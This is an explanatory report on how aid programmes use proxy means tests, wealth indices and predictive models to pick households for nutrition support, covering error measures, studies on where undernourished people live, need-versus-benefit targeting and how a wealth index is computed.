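# Predictive Models for Targeting Household Nutrition Support: Wealth Ranking, Subgroup Error and Allocation Between Regions

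## How nutrition programmes choose households

Nutrition targeting is the practice of choosing which households receive food, supplements or cash when a government or aid agency cannot serve everyone. Officials seldom know what a family earns or eats, so in many countries they predict its standard of living from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as housing, schooling, the number of children or whether the family has a motorcycle. Families with the lowest predicted standard of living are chosen. The method comes from anti-poverty work, and nutrition programmes often use its lists of households, so it matters whether a score built to find poor families also finds undernourished people.

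### What programmes give, and why they ration it

Agencies such as the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food-aid body, distribute rations or money to buy food. Other programmes give supplements to particular groups. Pakistan's Benazir Nashonuma Programme provides a nutrient-rich paste to pregnant and breastfeeding women and to children under two, and cash stipends to mothers who use preventive health services, according to the World Health Organization brief *Benazir Nashonuma Programme* (2026). Indonesia serves free meals, mostly through schools. Rich countries run several schemes at once. In the United States, over 40 million people get help buying food, about 7 million women, infants and children get a separate nutrition package, and over 20 million children eat free or reduced-price school meals, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Food Assistance*.

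A ration feeds a household, a supplement is for one mother or one child, and a school meal goes to the pupils who are at school. A ranking of households therefore fits the ration best.

Nutrition programmes ration support because they are short of money. WFP plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, because funding has not kept up with need, according to a WFP article on allAfrica (2026). As many as 266 million people faced acute hunger in 2025, an estimated 39 million of them at emergency levels or worse, according to a WFP press release, also on allAfrica (2026). WFP's planned caseload for 2027 equals only about a third of those 266 million people, though other agencies also provide support.

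Programmes that begin with broad ambitions can also start rationing later. Indonesia's government set aside 335 trillion rupiah for free meals in 2026 and aimed to reach 83 million pupils and pregnant women by the end of the year. By July it had cut the budget to a provisional 229 trillion (about US$12.8 billion), and officials said that the number of recipients would fall, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia further cuts budget of president's free meals scheme* (2026). By then the National Nutrition Agency had temporarily dropped 76 schools in Java, whose nearly 40,000 pupils it judged able to feed themselves properly, as CNN Indonesia's *BGN Coret Sementara 76 Sekolah di Jawa dari Sasaran MBG, Ini Alasannya* (2026) reported. In November the agency's head promised priority for remote regions, districts with high rates of stunting, pregnant and breastfeeding women and children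 under five, according to Jawa Pos' *Kepala BGN Pastikan MBG 2.0 Tepat Sasaran dan Akuntabel* (2026). These rules select by school, place and stage of life, and none of them requires a score for each family.

A family wrongly rejected from a programme that works loses its benefits. Researchers at Aga Khan University followed two groups of Pakistani women from early pregnancy. Both groups belonged to the national cash-transfer scheme, but only one took part in the Nashonuma nutrition programme. According to WHO's brief, stunting at six months of age was 22% lower among the participants' children, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. The researchers did not assign women to the groups at random, so differences between those who joined and those who did not may explain part of the gap.

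### Stunting, wasting and underweight

A stunted child is too short for their age, and a wasted child is too thin for their height. UNICEF counts a child as stunted or wasted when the measurement is more than two standard deviations below the median of a reference population, and as severely stunted or wasted when it is more than three below. The reference comes from the growth standards WHO published in 2006, which drew on research with more than 8,000 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. In a healthy population, about 2 children in 100 would fall below the two-deviation line. In 2024, 23.2% of children under five worldwide were stunted and 6.6% were wasted.

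Wasting also changes faster than stunting. It follows recent weight loss, and UNICEF notes that its prevalence in badly affected countries can double from one season to another. Stunting builds up over a long time and stays fairly steady through the year. Household assets change slowly too, so a score based on them is more likely to track stunting than to identify a child who lost weight last month.

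WHO's *Malnutrition* (2025) defines underweight in children as low weight for age, which may result from shortness, thinness or both. Adult women are usually classed as underweight if their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is below 18.5. WHO also counts shortages of vitamins and minerals as undernutrition. From here on, "undernutrition" means only stunting, wasting or, among women, underweight, because survey teams can weigh and measure people far more easily than they can test blood.

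### From survey to beneficiary list

Programmes usually choose households with a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption or income to decide whether it is eligible. In a sample survey, interviewers question some thousands of households in detail and record what each one consumes. Statisticians use these answers to fit a formula that predicts consumption from a few easily observed facts. Registration staff then ask every household that might qualify about those facts, and the formula turns the answers into a score. Some studies instead use a wealth index, which summarises assets, housing and services without measuring consumption.

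Predictive models are appealing in large part because many people work informally. Roughly six in ten Indonesian workers have informal jobs, so officials can hardly verify incomes, and detailed spending data exist only for households in sample surveys, an analyst at the Mandiri Institute wrote in The Jakarta Post.

Bangladesh began a door-to-door survey in October 2026 to register households for its Family Card, a monthly cash payment to women who head households, which the government promotes as a food and nutrition measure. The survey aimed to record about 44.5 million households by December, according to *চলতি অর্থবছরে পাবেন ৪১ লাখ নারী* (2026), a report in the Dhaka newspaper Manab Zamin. The programme has 4.1 million new places for the financial year, about one for every eleven households the survey aimed to record. Programmes often apply fixed exclusion rules alongside any ranking.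 The Family Card excludes eight categories of person or household, as Manab Zamin reported in August 2026.

The next step is to set a cut-off, the score at which a household becomes eligible. Pakistan's Kafaalat, the cash scheme from which Nashonuma draws its mothers, scores households from 0 to 100, and the board of its parent agency sets the cut-off, according to WFP. During the 2010s, households scoring 16.17 or lower qualified. Durr-e-Nayab, an economist at the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, measured the effect of the cash by comparing households just above and below the cut-off. The comparison works because these families were so alike, which also makes exclusion harder to accept for those just above it.

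A programme can also define its cut-off as a share of the population. Indonesia's social registry has treated the poorest 40% as eligible, and Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, used the same cut-off to test new scoring methods. Unlike a fixed score, a fixed share sets the number of beneficiaries in advance, but the qualifying score can change.

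Many programmes divide places between regions before ranking families. Each region receives a quota, and local offices fill it from the lowest score upwards. The effective cut-off therefore differs between regions, and a family may qualify on one side of a provincial border with a score that would be too high on the other. Finally, staff check the beneficiary list for false or outdated entries. Nutrition support may have a further condition, as in Pakistan, where a woman must live in a Kafaalat household and also be pregnant or have a child under two.

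Governments now use scores of this kind to decide who is entitled to support. Pakistan's government uses one to choose the households from which the Nashonuma programme enrols mothers, and in July 2026 it extended the programme for three years, according to Radio Pakistan's *3-year extension announced for Benazir Nashonuma Programme* (2026). Indonesia has used proxy means tests since 2008 and ranks families in ten bands that determine their access to many kinds of social assistance, though about a third of the very poorest households received none in 2025. Chile, Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines have used similar methods, according to the Mandiri analyst.

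### Ranking households, flagging children, mapping areas

Prediction does three separate jobs in this field, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

Ranking orders households from worst off to best off. Only the order matters, because the programme fills its places starting with the worst off.

Flagging children at risk means estimating the chance that a child is, or will become, stunted or wasted, so that a health worker can visit, measure and treat the child. Such children may live in any household, including a well-off one. Nashonuma's centres find acutely malnourished children by screening them directly, which is more reliable than a prediction but reaches only children whose families bring them in.

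Area mapping estimates the rate of poverty or undernutrition in each village or district, often by combining survey data with satellite images. The resulting map doesn't identify individual households, so it is best suited to setting regional quotas. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray describe a food voucher programme in Burkina Faso in which geographical targeting identified vulnerable districts well, but the proxy means test did poorly at identifying the most vulnerable households within them.

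### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 200 of them in need, and a budget for 200 places. The programme scores every household and selects the 200 with the lowest scores, of which 90 are in need.

| | In need | Not in need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not selected | 110 | 690 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of households in need that the programme leaves out, 110 of 200, or 55%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share that it reaches, 90 of 200, or 45%. Inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not in need, also 110 of 200, or 55%. Precision is the share of selected households that are in need, 45%. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray use the same formulas for exclusion and inclusion error. Some evaluations instead calculate inclusion error by dividing the 110 wrongly selected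 households by all 800 that are not in need, which gives about 14% for the same list, so readers have to check the denominator before comparing studies.

Inclusion and exclusion errors are equal when there are as many places as households in need. Each place that goes to a household not in need is one that a household in need does not get, so the two counts match, and both are divided by the same 200. When the numbers of places and households in need are unequal, the errors differ. If the budget paid for only 100 places, a perfect score would have no inclusion error but would still leave out half of the households in need.

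An error rate also means little without a benchmark. A lottery for the 200 places would reach about 40 households in need, an error rate of 80%. The score in the example does much better than that but still misses most households in need. If 40% of households were in need and 40% got places, a lottery would miss only 60% of those in need.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the whole ranking instead of one cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random household in need as needier than a random household not in need, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The district contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. Given the list of selected households, 90 × 690 = 62,100 pairs are in the right order and 110 × 110 = 12,100 are in the wrong one. The other 85,800 depend on the order within the selected group and within the rejected group.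 If that order were random, the AUROC would be about 0.66, but it could be as low as 0.39 or as high as 0.92 with the same families on the list. A model with a high AUROC can therefore still miss 55% of the households in need at the cut-off set by the budget.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. Suppose the model gave each household a probability of need, and the probabilities of the 200 selected households averaged 45%. Ninety of them were in need, so the prediction was right on average. If the probabilities had averaged 60%, officials would have expected 120 households in need and found 90. Halving every probability would make the predictions too low but would not change the ranking, the list of selected households or the AUROC. This would not affect a programme that fills 200 places from one ranking, but a ministry that adds up the probabilities to decide how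 many places each district gets would allocate half as many as it should.

### Where a list can go wrong

The 55% in the example depends on what "in need" means. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray report that a scoring method that takes account of neighbouring districts cut exclusion error from 28% to 20%, but their test defined poor households by low spending per person and used no measurements of children's weight or height. The quantity a model is trained to predict is its target label. Spending may be a poor proxy for nutritional need, so a model with spending as its label may rank households well by spending but miss a stunted child or an underweight mother in a household with a decent roof and a steady wage.

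An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 120 of the 200 households in need are rural and 80 are urban, and that the programme misses 48 of the rural households and 62 of the urban ones. Total exclusion error is still 55%, but it is 40% for rural households and nearly 78% for urban ones. Similar gaps could exist between large and small families, or between households headed by men and by women.

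The division of places between regions can cause errors that better household scores cannot fix. If 130 of the 200 households in need live in a northern region and 70 in a southern one, and each region gets 100 places, even a perfect ranking within each region leaves out 30 northern households in need and gives 30 southern places to households that are not in need. Moving 30 places from the south to the north would correct both errors.

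## Choosing what to rank households by

A programme has to decide what its score should predict before statisticians can build it. Most programmes predict consumption, but a nutrition programme could instead rank households by the chance that someone in them is undernourished, or by how much each would gain from the ration. Each choice directs the same budget to different families, and researchers have compared the results in several countries.

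### Where undernourished people live

The largest test comes from sub-Saharan Africa. In *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) asked whether a programme that reaches poor households also reaches undernourished people. They used the latest Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), the standard national household surveys, from 30 countries, with body measurements for about 390,000 women and children. They measured living standards with each survey's wealth index. In these countries, 11% of women were underweight, 32% of children under five were stunted and 9% were wasted.

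*Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2019) ranked each country's households from poorest to richest and found that about three quarters of undernourished people lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%. An earlier version of the study reported the same fractions.

On these figures, a programme that enrolled exactly the poorest fifth of households would reach 25% of underweight women, 29% of stunted children and 27% of wasted children. Its exclusion error would be between 71% and 75%, compared with about 80% for a lottery with the same number of places.

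Even that small gain is overstated for children, because poor households have more young children. The poorest 20% of households contain about 23.5% of all under-fives, so choosing the same number of children at random would reach about 23.5% of stunted children, compared with 29% for the wealth ranking.

The shares behind these averages vary widely between countries. In Cameroon, 49% of wasted children lived in the poorest fifth of households, and in Gabon, 54% of stunted children did. In Senegal, only 16% of wasted children lived in the poorest fifth, fewer than a random selection of the same number of households would be expected to reach. In Niger, where more than a third of children were stunted, just under 20% of stunted children lived in the poorest fifth.

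### Why a real wealth effect reaches so few people

Brown and colleagues found, as economists had before them, that undernutrition becomes rarer as households become richer. Averaged over the countries, a household wealth index one standard deviation higher was associated with increases of 0.29 standard deviations in children's height for age, 0.26 in women's body mass index and only 0.09 in children's weight for height. Wealth therefore tracks stunting much better than wasting, and in five countries, including Senegal and Sierra Leone, wasting showed little or no link with wealth.

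A programme needs to know its recall, which depends on how likely a stunted child is to be poor. The wealth effect bears on how likely a poor child is to be stunted, which can be a very different number. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children live in poor households, and that 90 of those 200 are stunted (45%), compared with 220 of the other 800 (27.5%). A poor child is over one and a half times as likely to be stunted, yet only 90 of the 310 stunted children (29%) live in poor households, because the better-off group is four times as large.

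In symbols, the quantity that matters is

Pr(poor | undernourished) = Pr(poor and undernourished) / Pr(undernourished).

If a fifth of people count as poor and more than a fifth are undernourished, some undernourished people must live outside poor households, even if all the poor are undernourished. Burundi had one of the study's strongest links between wealth and height, about 0.5 standard deviations, but 52% of its children were stunted. A programme with places for a fifth of children could have reached at most about 39% of those who were stunted, whatever ranking it used, and would have reached 23% using the wealth index.

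Brown and colleagues use a small model to show why undernutrition also occurs in richer households. Let w be a household's wealth, scaled so that the poverty line is 1, and let n be one member's nutritional status, scaled so that anyone below 1 is undernourished. Let ε, which runs from 0 to 1, represent everything else that holds this person back, such as the share of the family's food that goes to other members. Expected nutrition rises with w and falls with ε, so for each value of ε there is a minimum wealth, w\*, at which the person escapes undernutrition.

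If ε is 0 and a household on the poverty line has enough to feed everyone properly, then w\* lies at or below the poverty line, every undernourished person lives in a poor household, and a programme for the poor reaches all of them. As ε grows, w\* rises above the poverty line, and some undernourished people live in households that are not poor. When ε approaches its maximum, even wealthy households contain undernourished members. The share of undernourished people who live in poor households then falls to the share of all households that are poor, which is the share a lottery would reach. Nutrition still improves with wealth for any given ε.

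Researchers often summarise the link between wealth and undernutrition with a concentration index. They rank households from poorest to richest and plot the share of all undernourished people found among the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. If wealth made no difference, the curve would be a diagonal line. The index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, with a minus sign when undernutrition is more common among the poor. Published indices are nearly always negative, which earlier authors took as proof that undernutrition concentrates among the poor. But Brown and colleagues note that they are rarely more negative than −0.3, and that the median for stunting in one collection of 80 developing countries was −0.15.

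An index of −0.15 is hard to picture until it is turned back into a share of people reached. The paper approximates the curve with a quadratic: if a programme covers a fraction p of households, starting with the poorest, it reaches a fraction

p + βp(1 − p)

of the undernourished, where a larger β means more concentration among the poor. Twice the area between this curve and the diagonal is β/3, so an index of −0.15 corresponds to β = 0.45. At 20% coverage the formula gives 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.16, or 27%. At 40% coverage it gives 51%. These are very close to the shares that the surveys show. Even an index of −0.3, at the edge of the published range, would give only 34% at 20% coverage.

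Countries with more undernutrition also had a larger share of it outside poor households. The correlation between a country's stunting rate and the share of its stunted children in the poorest fifth was −0.61. This is partly because the ceiling on that share drops as the stunting rate rises, but ranking households by wealth still tends to find a smaller share of stunted children where stunting is more common.

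### Unequal sharing, shared disease and the limits of the data

Two explanations for the spread matter most for the choice of label. Families may share food and care unequally, in which case no household score can identify which member gets too little. The neighbourhood may also make people ill regardless of their household's assets, through bad water, poor sanitation and infections that stop the body from absorbing food.

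Seven of the surveys also weighed men, and they provide direct evidence of inequality within households. In those countries, nearly three quarters of the underweight women in male-headed households lived with a head who was not underweight. To test the effect of this inequality, Brown and colleagues gave every adult the average body mass index of the adults in the household, gave every child the average score of the children, and repeated the count. The share of underweight women who lived in the poorest fifth of households rose from about 23% to 25%. The shares for stunted and wasted children hardly changed.

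The result suggests that unequal sharing explains only a little of the spread. The test is weak for children, though, because it averages them only with other children. Averaging changes nothing in a household with a single under-five, so the test would not detect inequality in a family that fed its adults well and its one small child badly.

The evidence for shared disease is indirect. Mothers at every level of wealth reported recent fever and diarrhoea in their children, with rates only slightly lower among richer families. This fits the idea that richer families cannot use their money to escape a poor health environment, but the surveys cannot show how much stunting would disappear without these infections.

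Some of the spread might also come from the data. Children who died before the survey team arrived have no measurements, and deaths are more common in poor families, so the surveys may understate how concentrated undernutrition is among the poor. The researchers checked this by adding the dead children back and assuming that all of them had been undernourished. The share of all stunted children who lived in the poorest fifth of households fell from 29% to 28%. The change was small because child deaths are also spread widely, with only about 26% of them in the poorest fifth by the paper's averages.

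Surveyors often get a baby's length or a toddler's age wrong, which could also distort the results. Excluding children under 18 months left the results almost unchanged. Wealth ranking was slightly better at finding severely stunted children, 33% of whom lived in the poorest fifth.

The wealth index is a more serious limitation. It counts durable goods and housing but not earnings, and it may barely change when a family has a bad year. A proxy means test normally predicts consumption instead. For seven countries, the researchers had surveys that recorded both consumption and children's body measurements. Ranking households by consumption per person placed about 33% of stunted and wasted children in the poorest fifth and 56% to 57% in the poorest 40%, which is slightly better than the wealth index and leads to the same conclusion. This ranking used measured consumption, which a programme would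 never have. A proxy means test only approximates it and would probably do worse.

All the surveys are at least nine years old. Stunting rates have changed since, so a programme should repeat the count on its own latest survey before relying on these percentages.

### The same count in South Asia

The African result could have been specific to Africa, where poverty is deep and disease is common. Brown, Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Unequal Households or Communities?*, repeated the analysis with DHS data from Bangladesh, India, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. They could include men only in India, the Maldives and Nepal.

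| Share living in the poorest households | Africa, poorest 20% | Africa, poorest 40% | South Asia, poorest 20% | South Asia, poorest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight women | 25% | 48% | 27% | 53% |
| Underweight men | – | – | 23% | 49% |
| Stunted children | 29% | 55% | 34% | 60% |
| Wasted children | 27% | 51% | 28% | 51% |

Wealth identifies undernourished people somewhat better in South Asia, mainly for stunting, and India dominates the regional average. In the paper's figures, the poorest 40% of households included just over half of the underweight women and wasted children and 60% of the stunted children, although it states that most undernourished people were outside that group. The figures support its claim about the poorest 20%, since roughly 70% of undernourished people lived elsewhere. National figures vary here too, with the poorest 20% of households including 44% of underweight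 women in Pakistan and 15% in the Maldives.

The South Asian data also show that two thirds of undernourished people lived with someone who was adequately nourished. Among the people measured, nobody was undernourished in 61% of households, everybody was in 12%, and some but not all were in the remaining 27%. Surveyors measured only about two people in an average household of five, so the true share of mixed households is probably higher.

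Brown, Kandpal and colleagues found that 40% to 44% of the total inequality in weight and height across all ages lay within households rather than between them. Among young children alone, the share was about 20%. Only 10% to 13% of the inequality across all ages lay between communities, the small areas from which surveys draw their samples. Undernourished people are therefore hard to find by picking out either needy villages or needy families.

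They also compared several rules for choosing people, including household wealth, sanitation and age. Selecting by age alone made fewer errors than selecting by wealth, and the other rules did no better than wealth. All of them missed most undernourished people, so a later section discusses how widely such programmes should extend.

### Training on undernutrition itself

If wealth is a weak guide, a programme could instead train its model on body measurements, provided the survey includes them. Brown and colleagues tried this with their African data. One regression predicted each person's measurement from facts about the household: the wealth index, each asset separately, the size and make-up of the family, the characteristics of the head, the region and the month of the survey. A second regression added age, education and marital status for women, and age, sex and details of the mother for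 children. The researchers then ranked people by the predicted value and looked at the bottom 20%.

| Share found in the bottom 20% of the ranking | Wealth index | Regression on household facts | Regression with individual facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight women | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Stunted children | 29% | 29% | 33% |
| Wasted children | 27% | 32% | 37% |

Changing the label and adding individual facts raised recall by as much as twelve points, more than any other change tested. Recall for stunting was harder to improve. Retraining on household facts left it at 29%, and among the bottom 40% it fell slightly, from 55% to 53%. The wealth index already captures most of the link between a household's possessions and a child's height, so reweighting the same facts adds little. Individual facts did help, but a list that depends on a woman's age or a child's sex ranks people rather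 than households, so it suits supplements better than household rations.

The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers appear to have tested the regressions on the same people they used to fit them. Predicting undernutrition instead of consumption should still produce a better list, but even the best model missed nearly two thirds of undernourished people at 20% coverage.

### Need against benefit

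Ranking households by poverty or undernutrition puts the worst-off first, but it does not measure whether help will benefit them. Grain may do little for a child who is undernourished because of constant diarrhoea, but a lot for a child whose household has just lost its wage. If a programme's effects differ between households, officials have to decide how much priority to give those that start with least and those that would gain most.

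Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, put the choice into a formula. Let Y⁰ be what a household would have without help, let Δ be how much help would add, and let T be 1 if the household gets help and 0 if it does not. The planner picks households to make the total of

W(Y⁰ + T × Δ)

as large as possible. W turns an outcome such as consumption into a social value. It rises more slowly as a household gets richer, so that a given gain counts for more in a poor family. If Δ is the same for everyone, the planner should simply help the poorest. If Δ varies, the answer depends on how fast W flattens out.

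The researchers tested this with a charity's unconditional cash programme in rural Kenya. A simple means test had already selected the poorest 35% to 40% of households in the villages, and the sample contained 4,749 eligible households. The experiment had randomised who received the money and when. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each household's consumption without the cash and, separately, how much the cash would raise it, using only the kind of facts that a proxy means test collects. They then compared the half of households predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain the most.

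Consumption per person was 45% lower in the deprived half than in the half with the larger gains, but the cash raised consumption 64% more in that second half. On those averages, a planner who can serve only one half should choose the deprived one only if an extra shilling there counts for more than about 1.6 times as much as in the other. Household size had the largest influence on both predictions. Larger households gained more from the cash and fared better without it. Households with middle-aged heads tended to gain most, and those with young or old heads tended to be the most deprived.

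For the values of W that economists usually consider, the planner chose at least as many households from the high-gain group as from the deprived group. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that ranking by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

How far this carries over to nutrition is uncertain. Part of the gain from cash seems to have come from investment, since the households that gained most were also more likely to have applied for a loan in the previous year. Households can't invest a food ration in the same way. The one nutritional result in the Kenyan study went the other way, with more deprived households improving more on an index of food security. Haushofer and colleagues distrust that index because it seems to reflect food per person, and every household received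 the same sum, so large families had less per person. When they looked at total food consumption, the trade-off returned. For a nutrition programme, however, food per person is closer to what matters, and a fixed ration has less effect in a large family.

### Food boxes in Egypt

Mahmoud and Kurdi (2025), in *Targeting of Food Aid Programs*, directly examined need and benefit in food aid through an experiment with the Egyptian Food Bank, a large charity that gives monthly food boxes to poor households, with priority for women who head a household without a stable income. The experiment randomly assigned 150 communities, with 16 eligible households sampled in each, to receive one of two boxes or neither. The staple box held nine calorie-rich items common in Egyptian homes, such as rice, pasta and oil. The nutrition-sensitive box held 17 items, with about 25% more calories and far more variety,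 at double the price.

Surveyors interviewed households between August and October 2022 and again in March 2023, after at least three monthly deliveries. They recorded three outcomes. The first was the household head's calorie intake, based on a detailed recall of the previous day. The second was dietary diversity, the number of food groups out of 12 that the household had eaten in a week. The third was perceived food insecurity, a score from 0 to 8 that counts experiences such as worrying about food, skipping meals or going a whole day without eating.

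Control households ate 78% of the recommended calories and scored 6 out of 8 for food insecurity. The staple box raised calorie intake by 3% of the recommended amount, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. It also lowered food insecurity by about a third of a point and added about a third of a food group to household diets. The nutrition-sensitive box raised calorie intake by 6% of the recommended amount, lowered food insecurity by 0.7 points and added 0.9 food groups.

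The effects were much larger in some households than these averages. The researchers trained several machine-learning models on facts that officials could check, such as schooling, employment, housing and appliances, and withheld data on the households' earlier diets. They then sorted households into fifths by predicted gain. In the top fifth, the staple box raised calories by nearly five times the average effect. With either box, only the top fifth had a clearly measurable gain in calories.

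Mahmoud and Kurdi predicted each household's outcome without a box and compared it with the household's predicted gain from receiving one. Under both boxes, the households that would otherwise have eaten the fewest calories or the least varied diets gained the most on those measures, so an official who ranked households by need would also have captured most of the benefit. For perceived food insecurity under the staple box, however, households with moderate predicted insecurity improved more than those with the worst, and higher predicted insecurity was correlated with smaller improvement (0.34). They suggest that the same help can move a household near the margin past a threshold, such as no longer skipping meals, but leave a worse-off household below it.

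The agreement between need and predicted benefit should be treated with some caution because it could partly reflect prediction errors. One set of models predicted outcomes without a box, another predicted outcomes with a box, and the predicted gain was the difference. If the first set predicts too low an outcome for a household, that household appears both needier and likely to gain more. Haushofer and colleagues describe a similar bias in conventional methods, and they chose a method designed to measure differences in gains. The exception in the Egyptian results runs against the bias, so it is harder to dismiss than the agreement.

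Households with the largest predicted calorie gains from the staple box had more unemployed members, but also more educated heads, better washing machines and internet access. The researchers interpreted these households as "asset-rich, cash-poor", having recently lost income. A wealth index or a proxy means test would rank such households among the wealthiest and exclude them. For the nutrition-sensitive box, the largest calorie gains went to poorer, less educated and more rural households, which an asset score would select. For dietary diversity, the largest gains went to small households with educated heads and no ration card for Egypt's subsidised food.

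The right ranking depends on the contents of the box and on the outcome the programme is meant to improve. The trial cannot settle how a wider programme should rank people. Local organisations had already picked every household in the sample as needy, so the comparison covers degrees of need among poor families and leaves out undernourished people in better-off ones. The outcomes were also limited to diets and perceptions over a few months, and did not include the children's weight or other body measurements.

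### Three lists in Niger

The studies in Egypt and Kenya predicted what other rankings would achieve. *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) compares methods that Niger's government actually used in a national cash programme, which paid about US$20 a month for two years. In 318 villages, officials chose beneficiaries by a method assigned at random.

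Some villages used a proxy means test that predicted average consumption over the year. Others used the same kind of formula, with the same types of facts, to predict a food consumption score for the lean season, the hungry months before the harvest. This score reflects how often a household eats different kinds of food. In each of the remaining villages, residents elected three committees of five people to rank households: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders and one mixed. The committees sorted cards, one for each household, on to a board coloured red, yellow and green according to how well the household could meet its needs through the year. Field staff then averaged the three rankings.

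Only the proxy means test did best at the task it was designed for. The households it selected consumed 15% less per person than those the committees chose, and their poverty rate was eight percentage points higher. Compared with households selected by the food-insecurity formula, they consumed 11% less per person and had a poverty rate five percentage points higher. The three methods performed about equally on food security, assets, income and children's body measurements, so the formula trained to find food-insecure households did not find more of them.

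The timing of the survey and the similarity of the households explain at least part of that last result. The formula predicted hunger in the lean season, but the surveyors collected their baseline data between September and December, around the harvest, when food insecurity is normally lowest. Only 13% of households were food insecure then, so the data were a weak test of a lean-season formula. In addition, 85% of households were below the national poverty line, an unusually even population in which any method would have had little to distinguish one household from another.

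Other evidence from Niger supports that reading. In simulations in *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?*, which follow the same households over time, proxy means tests were better at finding persistently poor households, while household economy analysis, which humanitarian agencies use to judge who will run short of food, was better at finding temporarily food-insecure ones. A programme that wants to prevent a seasonal rise in wasting may therefore need a different ranking from one that supports the chronically poor.

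In the same experiment, surveyors returned to about half the villages three to five months after payments began and found that food security had improved most among households that the proxy means test had selected. As with calories in Egypt, the families in greatest need seem to have gained most. In these villages, a consumption label worked at least as well as a food-security label for improving food security, although the follow-up was short and the lean-season test never took place.

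Villagers judged all three methods fairly legitimate, and people who had received nothing tended to prefer a formula, perhaps partly because they had seen how committees worked. Some committee members tried to manipulate the rankings, and almost half of respondents said that members might try to benefit themselves. Comparing three committees limited the effect of this. More importantly, Premand and Schnitzer found that the differences between methods were small compared with the number of poor households that the budget left out.

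### When a convenient label stands in for need

Governments use consumption as the label largely because surveys measure it and poverty policy already uses it. American health systems made a similar choice of convenience in the 2010s, and the results became the standard example of the risks in choosing a label. They used commercial software to pick patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software ranked patients by predicted cost of care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

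Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Their lower costs made them appear healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

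Working with the software's manufacturer, the researchers removed 84% of the bias by training the model on a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Within weeks of publication, New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the insurer whose subsidiary sold the software, demanding that it investigate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use to guide care.

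The same mechanism can appear in nutrition data. A ministry might train a model on clinic records of children treated for wasting because these records are cheap and plentiful. They include only children whose families reach a clinic, so the model would predict few wasted children in remote or excluded families. Survey teams who weigh children at home avoid this bias if they also visit the remote households.

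## Building the wealth index and the household score

Once a programme has decided what its ranking should measure, statisticians combine each household's answers about roofs, toilets and schooling into one number. A wealth index and a proxy means test use much the same questions but take their weights from different sources, which explains many of the errors in each score.

### Computing a wealth index

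The economists Filmer and Pritchett proposed the usual method in 1998. The DHS and a similar international survey, the Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey, soon adopted it, according to Martel, Mbofana and Cousens (2021) in *The polychoric dual-component wealth index as an alternative to the DHS index*. *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, a paper on inequality in maternal and child health, reports that surveyors ask about goods such as refrigerators and beds, about walls, floors, water and toilets, and often about land and livestock.

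Suppose that a survey covers three households and four items.

| Household | Electricity | Television | Cement floor | Goats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a village | No | No | No | No | −1.12 |
| B, in a village | No | No | Yes | Yes | −1.12 |
| C, in a town | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2.24 |

Analysts first standardise each item to put rare and common items on one scale. They count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, subtract the item's average and divide by its standard deviation. One household in three has electricity, so C gets 1.41 for it and the others get −0.71. Two in three have a cement floor, so B and C get 0.71 and A gets −1.41.

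Principal component analysis then supplies the weights. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised answers that varies most between households when the squared weights add up to one. Here the weights are 0.63 for electricity, 0.63 for television, 0.32 for the floor and −0.32 for goats. Electricity and television get the largest weights because the same household has both, and goats get a negative weight because the household that keeps them has neither.

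A household's score is the sum of its standardised answers, each multiplied by its weight. For B this is

(0.63 × −0.71) + (0.63 × −0.71) + (0.32 × 0.71) + (−0.32 × 1.41) = −1.12.

In a real survey, analysts would give each person the score of their household, rank everyone and cut the ranking into fifths.

Households A and B have equal scores, although B has a cement floor and a herd of goats and A has nothing on the list. Owning goats lowers B's score by as much as the cement floor raises it. If B sold the goats and the weights stayed the same, its score would rise to −0.45.

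### Where the index misleads

The calculation finds possessions that tend to go together, without any direct measure of wealth, and in most surveys these are goods common in towns. Martel and colleagues explain that wealth concentrates in cities, so the first component mainly reflects urban forms of wealth and often gives land and livestock negative weights, as it did the goats. The index can also overstate the wealth of poor urban households. A tenant in a slum may have electricity and a concrete floor because the whole street does, and a programme with one national index could reject the tenant's family and accept a rural one that eats better.

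Some items separate households well in only one setting. *Malaria prevention in north-eastern Tanzania* notes that iron roofs vary more among rural houses than urban ones, so an index built from rural data alone would give them more weight.

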